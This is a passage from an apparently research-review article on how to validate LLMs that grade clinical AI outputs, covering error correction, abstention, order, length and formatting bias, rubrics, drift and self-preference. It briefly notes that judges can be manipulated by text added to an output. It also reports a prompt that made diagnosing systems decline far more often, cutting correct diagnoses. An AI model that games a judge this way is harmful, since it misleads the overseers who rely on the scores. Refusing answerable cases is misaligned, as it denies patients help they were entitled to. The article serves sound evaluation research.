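Judges sometimes noticed an error but still gave a "safe" verdict. Ghafouri read 40 explanations for "safe" verdicts, and in nine of them the judge acknowledged that a reported value contradicted the record. In such cases, the prompt or the threshold may be easier to fix than the model's medical knowledge. A majority vote of the six judges caught 87% of the errors, and adding a rule-based program that checked for things like missing blood tests raised this to 97%.

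### Divergence where the experts were unanimous

Pakull and colleagues also sorted the items by how far the experts agreed. In pointwise grading, the judges' scores differed most from the experts' on items where the experts all gave the same score. This looks alarming, because disagreement among the experts cannot explain the difference on those items.

Part of the result comes from the measure, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares two distributions of scores. With logarithms to base 2, it runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that don't overlap. If four experts all give a summary a 5 and the judge gives it a 4, the divergence is 1. If the experts give 3, 4, 4 and 5 and the judge gives a 4, the divergence is 0.31. A small disagreement therefore raises the divergence much more when the experts are unanimous.

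The judges' errors were, on average, slightly smaller when the experts agreed more. But the judges often gave an intermediate score even when every expert had chosen the same category, which matters if the category decides whether a text is released.

In pairwise grading, by contrast, the judges rarely declared a tie, so their verdicts differed strongly from the experts' on pairs the panel had disagreed on.

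### A South African jury that was too strict but kept the order

*Can LLMs Accurately Score Medical Diagnoses and Clinical Reasoning?* (Rouillard, Mundia and colleagues, 2026) reports a more favourable result from South African public hospitals. Panels of two specialists reviewed 300 real cases and agreed on a diagnosis for each. They then scored 300 diagnoses by AI systems and 30 by the treating doctors, from 1 to 5, for the main diagnosis, the list of alternatives, the reasoning and the patient's safety. A jury of three commercial models from 2025 (Claude Opus 4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3) scored the same diagnoses, and its score was the average of the three.

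On average, the jury scored 0.9 to 1.3 points lower than the specialists, depending on the criterion, but it ranked eight diagnosing systems in a similar order. The two rankings, based on the systems' average scores, had a Kendall correlation of 0.78. Scores for single diagnoses agreed less closely, with Spearman correlations between 0.52 and 0.68.

The 57.2% of categories changed in the Essen case study is hard to interpret without a human baseline, which the study doesn't give. The South African jury models gave exactly the same score as the specialists only 20% to 32% of the time, so by the Essen measure they would have changed at least 68% of the categories. But a second human panel that re-scored 30 of the diagnoses matched the first only 30% to 37% of the time.

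#### Recalibrating the scores

Rouillard and colleagues corrected the jury's strictness with isotonic regression. This method learns to convert the judge's scores into clinicians' scores, without ever converting a higher judge score into a lower clinician score. Suppose a judge gave ten diagnoses a score of 1, ten a 2, ten a 3 and ten a 4, and the clinicians' average scores for these groups were 2.0, 3.4, 3.0 and 4.5. Because the clinicians' average falls from 3.4 to 3.0 as the judge's score rises from 2 to 3, the method merges those two groups and converts both scores to their combined average, 3.2. It converts a 1 to 2.0 and a 4 to 4.5.

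To test the conversion, the team fitted it on four-fifths of the 330 diagnoses, applied it to the remaining fifth and repeated this until it had been tested on every diagnosis. The average gap between the jury and the specialists disappeared. The jury's typical error (root mean squared error) fell from 1.4 points to 1.0 for the main diagnosis and from 1.7 to 1.3 for safety.

Recalibration cannot correct errors in how the jury ranks diagnoses. The Spearman correlation for safety was 0.52 before recalibration and 0.51 after, so the jury was no better at telling dangerous diagnoses from safe ones. The conversion is also specific to these models, this prompt and these specialists, so a hospital that changes any of them has to refit it.

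#### Severe errors

In the study, the jury's rate of severe safety errors was 4.2%, compared with 16.7% for the second human panel. An error counted as severe when the specialists gave a diagnosis a safety score of 1 or 2 and another evaluator scored it at least three points higher. The team estimates a probability of about 96% that the jury's true rate is lower.

The comparison rests on very few cases. The percentages are consistent with 4 of 95 dangerous diagnoses for the jury and apparently 2 of 12 for the second panel. A 95% confidence interval for 2 of 12 runs from about 5% to 45%, and one fewer error would have halved the human panel's rate.

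The measure also favours strict evaluators. A judge that gave every diagnosis a safety score of 1 would never make a severe error. The jury scored safety 0.93 points too low on average, which makes a three-point overestimate unlikely. The 4.2% figure comes from these raw scores and may not hold after recalibration raises them.

The jury received the specialists' diagnosis and reasoning as the correct answer. It had to judge how far another diagnosis departed from that answer, which is much easier than working out what was wrong with the patient. The second human panel received the same information, so the comparison between the two is fair in this respect. But the result applies to benchmarks whose cases experts have already solved. It does not show that the jury could monitor new diagnoses on a ward, where no such answer exists.

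Even with the answer, the jury lacked some of the facts. In one disputed case, the specialists considered a treatment plan risky because the patient was young for a stroke, but the jury's prompt did not include the patient's age. The specialists also made mistakes, and in another case they marked down a diagnosis for omitting tuberculosis even though the diagnosis included it.

### Correcting a pass rate

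Many reports summarize a judge's verdicts as the share of outputs that passed. This figure is usually wrong even if the judge is fairly good, but a team that knows the judge's error rates can correct the figure.

Suppose 80% of a system's outputs are acceptable. The judge passes 95% of the acceptable outputs and 70% of the unacceptable ones, so it reports a pass rate of

0.80 × 0.95 + 0.20 × 0.70 = 0.76 + 0.14 = 0.90.

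The report says 90%, and half of the unacceptable share seems to have vanished. To recover the true rate, let P be the reported pass rate, a the share of acceptable outputs that the judge passes and b the share of unacceptable outputs that it passes. Then

true rate = (P − b) / (a − b) = (0.90 − 0.70) / (0.95 − 0.70) = 0.20 / 0.25 = 0.80.

This is the Rogan–Gladen estimator, which epidemiologists use to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to LLM judges. The values of a and b come from a calibration set, a sample of outputs that both the clinicians and the judge have labelled.

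This judge overstates the pass rate when fewer than about 93% of the outputs are acceptable and understates it when more are. The two kinds of mistake can also cancel out. In the surgical study by Collaco and colleagues, the judge's pass rate (71.1%) was close to the physicians' (72.2%) because its 35 misses offset most of its 50 false alarms. That pass rate needed almost no correction, but even a corrected pass rate doesn't show which outputs are bad.

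#### When the correction fails

The correction divides by a − b, so it is unstable when the judge passes good and bad outputs at similar rates. In the example, a − b is 0.25, so any error in the reported rate is multiplied by four. If a and b are equal, the judge's verdicts contain no information about quality, and the correction is undefined because it divides by zero.

Clinicians' labels alone can give a more precise pass rate than the judge's corrected scores. Suppose the judge grades 1,000 outputs and clinicians label another 250, finding 50 unacceptable. Lee and colleagues' formula gives a 95% interval of roughly 65% to 97% for the corrected rate. If the 250 outputs are a random sample, the interval for the clinicians' own pass rate is about 75% to 85%, so the team would get a more precise estimate by ignoring the judge. If the judge separated good from bad outputs more sharply, the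 corrected rate would be the more precise estimate.

The correction also fails when a or b changes between the calibration set and the outputs being graded. This can happen when the unacceptable outputs differ in how convincing they are, but not when only the share of acceptable outputs changes. Suppose the judge passes 70% of system A's unacceptable outputs but 80% of system B's, because B writes more fluently, and reports a 90% pass rate for both. The true rates are 80% for A and 67% for B. A team that had measured the judge's errors only on A would correct both rates to 80% and conclude that the systems were equal.

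Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a worse case outside healthcare. On biology exam questions, the judge Mistral Large had an a − b of 0.09 on one model's answers and 0.38 on another's. When Fiedler used the same error rates to correct both models' results, the comparison could favour the wrong model with apparent confidence. Fiedler advises measuring a − b separately for each graded model before trusting any comparison.

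The same problem appears in clinical material. *Judge-dependent safety gains and model-specific helpfulness costs of evidence-sufficiency prompting* (Afrasyab, 2026) tested whether AI systems give fewer overconfident answers when the prompt tells them to list missing evidence first. The share of answers rated unsafe fell by 24.7 percentage points when GPT-5.4-nano was the judge, but by 13.1 when Claude Sonnet 5 graded the same answers. Both judges' ratings favored the new prompt, but a hospital weighing the safety benefit against any loss of helpfulness would have had two very different estimates of that benefit. GPT-5.4-nano rated far more answers unsafe, and the gap between the judges was 54 points for answers from Gemini 3.5 Flash but only 5 for those from Grok 4.3, so no single correction could fit both systems.

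Two physicians reviewed answers that GPT-5.4-nano had called unsafe and Sonnet had called safe, and they agreed with Sonnet on all 46 that they could assess. GPT-5.4-nano was too strict on these answers, but the four judges in *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* were too lenient, so a team cannot assume that LLM judges generally err in one direction.

The new prompt also cut correct diagnoses from 80.3% to 50.3% on cases with enough information for a diagnosis, because the systems declined to answer more often. The safety score counted those refusals as safe, so even a perfectly corrected safety rate would not have shown this loss.

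*Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of AI agents that handle transactions, points out that if a judge misses most faults, one can infer almost nothing about how common they are from a reported rate near zero. If a hospital's monitoring judge has flagged nothing for a month, clinicians need to read some of the outputs before the hospital can call the system safe.

### How many harmful errors a test needs

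Most test sets contain few harmful outputs, so estimates of a judge's sensitivity are imprecise. If a judge catches 45 of 50 harmful errors, its sensitivity is 90%, but the 95% interval runs from about 79% to 96%. The judge might miss as few as one harmful error in 25 or as many as one in five. The last column of the table assumes that 2% of outputs are harmful and that clinicians read a random sample of them all.

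| Harmful errors caught | Sensitivity | 95% interval | Outputs clinicians have to read |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 of 6 | 100% | 61% to 100% | 300 |
| 45 of 50 | 90% | 79% to 96% | 2,500 |
| 450 of 500 | 90% | 87% to 92% | 25,000 |

The top row is a real result from Afrasyab, who reports that GPT-5.4-nano caught all six answers that most of the physicians considered unsafe. Of the eight answers that at least one physician considered unsafe, it caught seven. Genovese and colleagues note that validations suffer from a shortage of very harmful examples and from disagreement over what counts as harm.

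A team can reduce the amount of reading by choosing material in which harmful errors are more common. Choosing by the judge's own flags would leave out the errors it missed and make its sensitivity look better than it is. Afrasyab instead selected cases with missing information and prompts that forced a definite answer, without using any judge's verdict. This raised the share of unsafe answers from 2–7% in the study's earlier samples to 9%.

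Deliberately inserting errors, as Ghafouri did, gives a team as many as it wants, but these may be easier or harder to spot than the errors AI systems make on their own. Only 12 of the study's 416 errors were in the most harmful category, and these were classified by fixed rules rather than by clinicians.

### Declining to rule and handing cases to clinicians

A judge can abstain and leave the case to a clinician, but current judges seldom do so, even when the prompt offers that option.

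In *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions*, the ten physicians and nine LLM judges could abstain if they lacked the expertise to assess an answer. The median physician abstained on 2.7% of answers to the easiest questions and 13.7% of answers to the hardest. The two judges closest to the physicians, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.4 Mini, gave a definite verdict on all 19,000 answers in the MedQADE benchmark. The two weakest judges abstained most, on 4% and 6% of answers, but hardly more often on hard questions than on easy ones.

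This doesn't prove that the strong judges were overconfident. Most of the physicians worked in neurology departments, while the questions came from flashcards for a general medical exam, so the physicians had good reason to abstain outside their field. The prompt gave the judges the role of a medical expert, which may have discouraged them from abstaining. Still, these judges never abstained, so a hospital could not have relied on them to refer hard cases.

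Abstention is useful only if the judge abstains where it would have been wrong. Suppose a judge makes 100 mistakes on 1,000 outputs and refers 200 outputs to clinicians. If the referrals are no better than random, about 80 mistakes remain among the other 800, and the error rate is still 10%. If the referrals include 60 of the mistakes, 40 remain and the error rate falls to 5%. A risk–coverage curve plots the error rate among decided cases against the share of cases the judge decides. A hospital can use it to choose how much clinician time to spend for a given reduction in errors.

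Judges rarely abstain unprompted, so the team needs another sign of doubt. A judge's stated confidence is unreliable. When Ghafouri asked judges for the probability that an action was unsafe, many gave a high probability but still returned a verdict of "safe". Disagreement among several judges doesn't reveal errors they share. In eight cases in the South African study, at least one jury model made a severe error, and in five of those most of the jury made it.

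Low scores from the jury were more useful because they could help a hospital decide which cases to review first. Rouillard and colleagues had the jury compare AI diagnoses with those of the treating doctors. The lower the jury's safety score, the more often the specialists later disagreed with the treating doctors.

If clinicians read only what a judge flags or refers, they never see the errors it passes. Reading a random sample of the passed outputs as well can reveal these errors, but the sample can't be small. The cautious judge in the earlier example flagged 390 of 1,000 passages and left 10 harmful ones among the 610 it passed. Clinicians who checked a random 60 of those 610 would find one harmful passage on average.

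## Changes that should not move a score: order, length, wording, repetition and model version

A judge is robust if its verdict stays the same when something irrelevant to clinical quality changes, such as the order of two summaries. A robust judge can still be wrong, like the stuck thermometer that Chen and colleagues describe. A judge that gives every discharge summary a 4 out of 5 is perfectly robust, but it also gives a 4 to a summary with a tenfold overdose. Real judges may also avoid the ends of a scale, a habit called central tendency. *Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters* (2026) examines this habit in LLMs that score clinical material and notes that errors at the ends of the scale matter most in screening.

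*Judge Reliability Harness* (2026), a set of stress tests for LLM judges, changes an output's layout, wording or length without changing its quality, which should leave the score the same. It also reverses the output's meaning, which should change the score.

Someone also has to check that a supposedly harmless edit doesn't change the meaning. For example, "the patient denies chest pain" implies that somebody asked, while "the patient did not mention chest pain" does not. In *Sense and Sensitivity* (2026), which tested triage models rather than judges, clinicians rated cases before and after a rewrite that changed the patient's gender or the tone. The clinicians' majority verdict changed in roughly 9% to 27% of cases, depending on the rewrite and the question. Some of those changes may be noise in the clinicians' ratings, but a team that skips this check could wrongly mark a judge down for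 responding to a real difference. The triage models still did worse on rewritten cases after the study excluded those where the clinicians' verdict had changed.

### Swapping the order of two candidates

To test for order effects, a team gives the judge every pair twice and reverses the order the second time. The simplest measure is the flip rate, the share of pairs whose winner changes. When Pakull and colleagues ran this test on the discharge summaries in Essen, flip rates ranged from 17% for Qwen3-235B Thinking to 34% for MedGemma, despite MedGemma's extra medical training.

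All the judges matched the clinicians less often when the human-written summary, which the clinicians usually preferred, came second. MedGemma's accuracy fell from 54% to 30%. For gpt-oss-120b it fell only from 50% to 48%, although it also reversed at least 17% of its verdicts, so reversals toward and away from the clinicians' choices must have largely cancelled out.

A second measure, position bias, captures only the net effect of order. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) defines it as the distance between 50% and the share of verdicts won by the first candidate. Across 21 judges tested on MT-Bench, a set of general chatbot answers, position bias ranged from 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.192 for the small model Qwen 3 8B. If there are no ties, the flip rate is at least twice the position bias, so Qwen 3 8B's verdict must have flipped on at least 38% of pairs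 when the order was swapped. Its verdicts were nonetheless almost identical between runs, with a test–retest reliability above 0.95.

The order in which a judge sees two systems' answers can decide which system wins. Suppose systems A and B are equally good, but in 20% of pairs the judge picks whichever answer comes first, regardless of quality. If A always comes first, it wins those 20 pairs out of 100 and half of the other 80, so it beats B by 60 to 40. Randomising the order removes A's advantage, although the verdicts on those 20 pairs remain arbitrary.

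*Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) measured a position bias of at most 0.04 in five judges and calls it negligible. One of the five, Gemini 2.5 Flash, had a bias of 0.125 in the study by Norman and colleagues. The most likely explanation is that Soumik's pairs consisted of two identical answers, which a judge can notice and declare a tie. Order can have a larger effect when two different answers are close in quality, so a clinical team should test with real pairs.

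The usual remedy is to ask the judge in both orders and record a tie if the verdicts differ. In Essen, this would have turned 17% to 34% of verdicts into ties, whereas the clinicians declared a tie in only 8%. Recording a tie is better than picking an arbitrary winner, but asking twice doubles the cost, and the ties leave fewer verdicts that favour one answer.

Position bias also depends on the exact model. On MT-Bench, it was 0.083 for GPT-5.4 and 0.004 for Claude Opus 4.6. Gemini 2.5 Flash was far more biased than Gemini 2.5 Pro, so a good result for one model is weak evidence about others in the same family.

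### Length, padding and layout

The length test is the hardest of these to interpret because a longer answer may be better, so a correlation between length and score does not prove bias. If a reply to a patient is longer because it names the warning signs that should send them to hospital, it deserves a higher score than a reply that leaves them out.

In the Rwandan study, Williams and colleagues compared how the judges and the clinicians responded to length when scoring the same answers. They calculated how much the odds of a higher score rose when an answer was one standard deviation longer. The last column of the table converts each odds ratio into a probability for an answer that would otherwise have had a 50% chance of the higher score.

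| Rater | Odds ratio | Chance of the higher score |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 3.38 | 77% |
| Claude-4.1-Opus | 2.57 | 72% |
| GPT-OSS | 1.98 | 66% |
| GPT-5 | 1.20 | 55% |
| Clinicians | 1.20 | 55% |
| MedGemma | 1.11 | 53% |

The prompt had told every judge not to let length affect its scores. This instruction clearly wasn't enough for three of them.

The clinicians' odds ratio is a better baseline than assuming length has no effect, because it includes any real advantage the clinicians saw in longer answers. It is still imperfect, since a busy clinician may skim a long answer and miss some of what it adds. But the scores on separate criteria also point towards bias. All the judges except GPT-5 were too lenient about irrelevant content but showed no such pattern for missing information, a combination that tends to favour longer answers.

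The length effect was also unrelated to a judge's overall performance. Claude-4.1-Opus matched the clinicians on more criteria than any other judge but had the second-largest length effect. GPT-5 responded to length exactly as the clinicians did, but its scores were far too harsh.

#### Adding words without content

To separate the effect of length from that of completeness, the team lengthens an existing answer without adding information, for example by restating the diagnosis in other words. If a clinician confirms that the substance has not changed, any gain in the score comes from the extra words.

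Soumik expanded 50 general-purpose answers to about 2.8 times their length and had judges compare them with the originals. The bias score is the share of verdicts for the longer answer minus the share for the shorter one, so an unbiased judge would score zero. Llama 3.3 70B scored +0.44, Gemini 2.5 Pro +0.40 and Gemini 2.5 Flash +0.24. GPT-4o was close to neutral at −0.04, and Claude Sonnet 4 chose the shorter answer slightly more often, scoring −0.12.

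Soumik also included 25 pairs in which the shorter answer had been cut off, so the longer one was more complete. All five judges chose the complete answer in 88% to 100% of these pairs. A judge can therefore recognise a truncated answer and still reward padding, and a test needs both kinds of pair to show this.

Norman and colleagues found much less evidence of length bias using a simple correlation. For all 21 of their judges, the correlation between the difference in length and the verdict was below 0.011. For Gemini 2.5 Pro it was 0.0025, yet the same model strongly preferred padded answers in Soumik's test. The two studies used different answers and prompts, but the contrast suggests that a correlation can miss a bias as well as indicate one that isn't there. If a judge favours longer answers in some pairs and shorter ones in others, the correlation can be close to zero.

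Padding can be a fault in clinical documents because it hides the facts the next clinician needs. A padded discharge summary should keep its score for accuracy but lose points for succinctness. The team has to write down the expected change for each criterion before running the test.

#### The same words in a different layout

In Soumik's study, layout had a larger effect than order or length for most judges. The test compared plain prose with the same content in Markdown, a simple code for headings, bullet points and bold type. The preference for Markdown was +0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, +0.68 for Claude Sonnet 4 and +0.10 for GPT-4o.

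Headings can make a text easier to read, so Soumik asked two people to compare 30 of the pairs. They preferred Markdown 57% of the time, while four of the five LLM judges preferred it in 73% to 97% of the same pairs. The human sample is small, but the gap is large. This gap could matter in a hospital whose record system strips out formatting, because the judge would give higher scores for formatting that clinicians never see.

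People can also manipulate a judge by adding text to an output to raise its score. Li and colleagues report in the MedJUDGE review that such attacks often succeed against general-purpose judges but have not been tested on clinical ones.

### Rating scales and scoring protocols

An LLM judge should give the same output an equivalent score when the scale changes. To compare a 1-to-5 scale with a 0-to-100 scale, a team subtracts the lowest possible score from each score and divides by the range. A 4 out of 5 becomes (4 − 1) / (5 − 1), or 0.75, which corresponds to 75 out of 100. None of the 49 studies in the MedJUDGE review tested whether scores stayed equivalent across scales.

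Changing the scoring protocol goes further, because it also changes the information the judge has. *AI Rater Discrimination Depends on Scoring Protocol in Complex Clinical Decision-Making* (Baek, Hur and Kim, 2026) reports on four open models that graded treatment plans for 16 invented patients with type 2 diabetes. The judges answered seven questions about each plan, such as whether it dealt with side effects, and scored every plan under two protocols. Under one, the judge gave a score from 0 to 100 based on its own medical knowledge. Under the other, it received a rubric written for that patient and gave each required element 0, 1 or 2 points, which the study converted into a percentage.

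Without the rubric, the average score was between 74 and 78 on every question. With it, the averages were 7.69 to 49.64 points lower. The largest drop, from 77 to 27, was on whether the plan met South Korea's reimbursement rules. The judges probably lacked detailed information about these rules but still gave high scores when they had no rubric.

The rubric also changed how well the judges separated better plans from worse ones. The graded systems wrote some plans with the help of reference documents and others without. On the question about side effects, the average scores were:

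| Protocol | Plans written without documents | Plans written with documents | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rubric | 69.4 | 83.5 | 14.2 |
| Patient-specific rubric | 12.1 | 84.3 | 72.2 |

Across the seven questions, the gap was 1.76 to 5.10 times wider with the rubric. Baek and colleagues conclude that scoring without a rubric cannot replace scoring with one when a question depends on the patient or local rules.

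This conclusion is plausible, but the design exaggerates the rubric's advantage. The rubrics and the reference documents covered the same clinical criteria, so plans written with the documents were bound to match the rubric well. The two protocols also used different scoring formats, so we can't tell how much of the change came from the rubric's content. No clinicians scored the plans, so a wider gap is not necessarily a more accurate one.

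The study is still strong evidence that scores from different protocols are not comparable, even for ranking. The judges scored plans by Gemma-4 higher than plans by Qwen-3.5 without the rubric, but reversed that order on all seven questions when they used it. A hospital choosing between the two models could have picked either one, depending on the protocol.

### Prompt wording

To test sensitivity to wording, a team writes several versions of the prompt that mean the same thing, runs them all on the same outputs and reports how much the scores vary. Baek and colleagues ran a similar test by putting the sections of their prompt in three different orders, which changed scores by less than one point out of 100 on average. This is limited evidence of robustness, because scores without the rubric barely varied anyway.

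They also changed the instructions for a full score. The lenient prompt accepted any safe and appropriate recommendation, while the strict one also required a link to the individual patient and a concrete next step. Stricter instructions should lower the scores, but without a rubric they lowered them by only 1.3 to 3.5 points, depending on the judge, compared with 4.2 to 8.2 points with a rubric. The small drop without a rubric is worrying because the instructions had redefined the top grade and the scores hardly changed. By contrast, Li and colleagues' review of 134 studies describes an exam grader that was lenient until it was prompted to mark more strictly.

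More detailed instructions don't reliably improve a judge. When Pakull and colleagues added the definitions used to train the human raters, the average error in pointwise grading rose for every model, by 1.5 to 25 percentage points. They suggest that the written rules override the meaning a model has already learned for words such as "thorough", but they did not test this.

Adding example judgments worked better, but not consistently. It reduced error in pointwise grading for three models and improved accuracy in pairwise grading for all six. In pass-or-fail grading, the share of harmful errors caught rose 16.7 percentage points for Qwen3-Next-80B and fell 14.8 points for Qwen3-235B Instruct. No prompt improved results in all three grading formats for any model.

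The Essen rules and the diabetes rubric had opposite effects partly because the rules defined general qualities, while the rubric listed what a good plan for one particular patient should include. The studies also measured different outcomes, since only Pakull and colleagues compared the scores with clinicians' scores. The safest approach is to choose a prompt using one set of clinician-rated outputs, then validate it unchanged on another.

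### Repeated runs

A language model can give different verdicts on the same output because it chooses its words partly at random. A setting called temperature controls the randomness. Norman and colleagues cite earlier tests in which judges repeated their verdict more than 95% of the time at a temperature of 0, but as little as 70% at 1. A team can measure this variation by having the judge grade each output several times without reusing stored answers.

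Lowering the temperature makes a judge's verdicts more repeatable, but it can also hide how close a decision was. For example, a judge that rates a summary "safe" in six runs out of ten at a higher temperature may return "safe" every time at a lower one.

Repeatability also depends on the grading format. Pakull and colleagues ran each Essen judge three times. In pass-or-fail grading, gpt-oss-120b was the most repeatable, with a disagreement rate of 6.5% between runs, and Qwen3-235B Instruct was the least repeatable, at 10.3%. In pointwise grading the order was reversed, with a standard deviation between runs of 0.03 points for Qwen3-235B Instruct and 0.29 for gpt-oss-120b.

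Qwen3-235B Instruct also caught more harmful errors in letters to cancer patients than any other judge. If a hospital used it as a safety check, some passages would pass or fail depending on the run. The hospital could run the judge three times and flag a passage if any run failed it, which would catch more errors but also raise more false alarms.

The protocol can also affect repeatability. In the diabetes study, the standard deviation between runs was about 3 points for Gemma-4 both with and without the rubric, but for Nemotron it rose from 5.7 to 12.6 points when the rubric was added. A team that adds a rubric therefore has to measure repeatability again.

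### The MedJUDGE pass marks

Few teams run any of these tests. Of the 49 studies in the MedJUDGE review, three tested for order effects and one for length. In response, Li and colleagues propose the MedJUDGE framework, which requires every clinical judge to pass three tests before it goes into use.

| Test | Procedure | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Order | Present the same content in different orders | Less than 5% score variance |
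| Rating scale | Grade the same content on different scales and convert the scores | Less than 5% variance after conversion |
| Length | Correlate scores with length in a sample controlled for quality | Correlation below 0.2 |

Li and colleagues call these numbers starting points that need testing on clinical tasks. They chose 5% because order barely affects good judges in general-domain tests and because clinical quality assurance uses similar tolerances. A correlation of 0.2 is the middle of the range that statisticians conventionally call a small effect, and a correlation below it means that length explains less than 4% of the variation in scores. They advise investigating borderline results further, such as a variance of 4% to 6%.

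These pass marks are better than none, but they have several weaknesses. "5% score variance" could mean the share of verdicts that change, the average shift as a share of the scale, or statistical variance. On a 1-to-5 scale, an average shift of 5% of the range is 0.2 points. That is trivial if most summaries score 2 or 5, but it could change many decisions if most score close to a passing score of 4.

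A length correlation below 0.2 is also hard to establish with a small sample. If a team finds a correlation of 0.1 in 100 outputs, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.10 to 0.29, so the true value could be above the limit. The team would need roughly 370 outputs to rule that out. The judge that always answers 4 would meet all three pass marks because its scores never change.

Setting a limit on how much a judge's score may move requires evidence about how the movement affects decisions. A team could make the edits on a set of clinician-rated outputs and count how often the change in score would lead to releasing an unsafe summary or selecting the worse system. It could also give clinicians the same edits, because it is hard to reject a judge for reacting to order if clinicians react at least as much. If judges whose scores moved less than the limit then made clearly fewer wrong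 decisions on new cases than judges whose scores moved more, the limit would be justified for that use. A judge that blocks messages to patients would probably need a stricter limit than one that ranks models over thousands of outputs.

### Drift and replacing the judge

A validated judge can become unreliable even if no one at the hospital changes it. Li and colleagues point out that companies often update commercial models without notice. Clinical guidelines also change, so an unchanged judge can start to reward outdated treatment. None of the 49 studies in their review tested whether a judge's performance held up over time.

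Locking the model version, where the provider allows it, prevents silent updates but doesn't keep the judge current with new guidelines. MedJUDGE therefore combines locked versions with recalibration, for instance every three months, and with sentinel cases, a fixed set of outputs with known correct grades that the judge regrades at regular intervals. If its performance moves by more than 5% from the original level, the hospital investigates. Because the cases never change, a shift in the results can't come from sicker patients or a new version of the graded system.

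The 5% alarm needs adjusting to the judge's normal variation. The Essen judges changed 6.5% to 10.3% of their pass-or-fail verdicts between runs, so an alarm that counted changed verdicts could go off even if nothing else had changed. A hospital should run the judge on the sentinel cases several times at the start to measure how much the results usually vary.

Sentinel cases can also go out of date. If a new guideline advises against a drug that a sentinel summary recommends, a judge that still approves the summary will appear stable. Clinicians have to review the correct grades whenever a relevant guideline changes.

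To find out why scores have shifted, the hospital needs to know what produced each one. Pakull and colleagues suggest storing the model version, prompt, random seed and time of every verdict in the hospital's own record system.

#### What happens when a new judge takes over

Teams eventually have to replace their judge, and a newer model may not be as good. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) tested this outside healthcare by keeping the answers fixed and changing only the judge, using four sizes of Qwen3 and four successive releases of MiniMax.

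Only two of the 18 tested steps from one model to the next clearly improved accuracy. Both were moves from the smallest Qwen3 model to the next size up. No MiniMax release was significantly more accurate than the one before it. This doesn't prove that the releases were equivalent. If a new judge corrects 12 of the old one's mistakes but makes 12 new ones, its accuracy is the same but 24 verdicts have changed.

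The more accurate judges were also less biased, but none was free of bias. Swapping the order of the answers changed 32.0% of verdicts for the smallest Qwen3 model and 11.7% to 14.7% for the MiniMax models. The newest release, MiniMax-M2.7, had the 14.7% rate. Yang and colleagues also added the same harmless padding to answers, and the resulting bias was 0.547 for the smallest Qwen3 model and about 0.13 for MiniMax.

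A public ranking of judges can't replace local revalidation either. In tests by Norman and colleagues, Llama 3.3 70B came fifth of 21 judges on MT-Bench but twentieth on JudgeBench, which has harder questions with objectively correct answers.

After any change to the judge's model or prompt, the team should run the old and new judges on the same clinician-rated outputs, compare them case by case and repeat the robustness tests. If a dashboard tracks scores over time, both judges should also grade the same live outputs for a while, so the team can tell whether a jump in scores came from the graded system or the judge.

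### Missing patient information

Removing a decisive fact from a case should change a judge's verdict. Suppose a patient asks whether they can take ibuprofen for back pain, and an AI system answers yes. That is reasonable for many adults but dangerous for someone with severe kidney disease. If the case omits the patient's kidney function, the judge cannot determine whether the answer is safe.

When a judge lacks information about the patient, the right verdict depends on whether the AI system had it. If the system also lacked it, the judge should fault the answer for not requesting it. If the system had the patient's record, the judge should give no verdict. Li and colleagues found no study that examined whether judges had the patient's details or used them properly.

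The missing fact may also be earlier in the conversation. Williams and colleagues, whose judges graded single answers, give the example of a chatbot that lists nearby bridges on request. The answer looks harmless unless the judge's input shows that the user has just lost their job and may be at risk of suicide.

A test could give the judge each case twice, once complete and once without the deciding fact. Without the complete version, a judge that always reports missing information would get full marks. This concern is realistic, because when GPT-5.4-nano flagged answers as unsafely overconfident in the study by Afrasyab, clinicians confirmed only about 15% of the flags. A report should therefore state how often the judge correctly labelled incomplete cases as impossible to settle and how often it wrongly gave complete cases that label.

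## Judges related to the models they grade: self-preference, shared blind spots and juries

Most published LLM judges in healthcare come from a single model family. In the MedJUDGE review, Li and colleagues found GPT models among the judges in 36 of 49 studies, and 27 of those used no other family. Only two of the 49 tested whether a judge favours output from its own family.

If GPT-5.5 drafts a reply to a patient and then grades it, the grade can be too high for several reasons. The judge may overrate the reply because its own model wrote it, which is self-preference. It may favor the fluent, orderly prose that most language models produce, in which case it would overrate a reply from Gemini too. Or it may miss a wrong dose because the model is no more accurate about the dose when grading than when writing, which is a shared blind spot. A judge from another company may eliminate self-preference,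 but it does little to reduce the bias toward AI prose, and it removes a blind spot only if the other company's model has the information the first one lacked.

### When a high score for one's own output is deserved

An LLM judge that ranks its own answers first may be right. Suppose physicians accept 80% of model A's answers and 60% of model B's. If model A judges the same answers and agrees with the physicians on every one, it rates itself 20 percentage points above B without any bias. Bias is the part of the score that quality doesn't explain, so a test for it has to keep the output the same and change either the judge or the label showing the output's source.

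The most direct test for self-preference compares the judge's pass rate with the clinicians' pass rate, separately for each graded system. If the judge's rate is 10 percentage points higher for its own model's answers and also 10 points higher for other models' answers, the judge is lenient but shows no self-preference. If it is 10 points higher for its own model's answers but only 2 points higher for the others, the 8-point difference is evidence of self-preference. Unrelated LLM judges can replace clinicians when clinician ratings are scarce, but their average rating is a weaker standard because they can all make the same mistake.

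Relabelling tests whether a text's stated source affects the judge's score. The team gives the judge the same text several times, attributing it to the judge's own model, a rival model or a physician. Any difference in score beyond the normal variation between runs must come from the label.

A judge can ignore labels and still favour its own style. One test is to have another model reword the text and a clinician confirm that the content is unchanged. If the judge's preference for its own output disappears after the rewording, it came from the style. If the preference remains, it more likely came from the content, such as an error that the writer and the judge share.

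### Evidence for and against self-preference

*Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* had five models both answer the MedQADE questions and grade the answers. For each of a model's own answers, the team took the model's verdict (1 for correct, 0 for incorrect) and subtracted the average verdict of the judges from other model families. Four of the five models graded their own answers more favourably than those judges did, by 7.9 to 16.3 percentage points. Qwen3-4B graded its own answers 4.4 points more harshly.

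The effect mostly extended to other models from the judge's family. In five of six pairings, the judge rated the related model's answers 4.0 to 11.5 points more favourably than judges from other families did. The exception was Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, which rated Gemini 2.5 Flash's answers 6.2 points less favourably.

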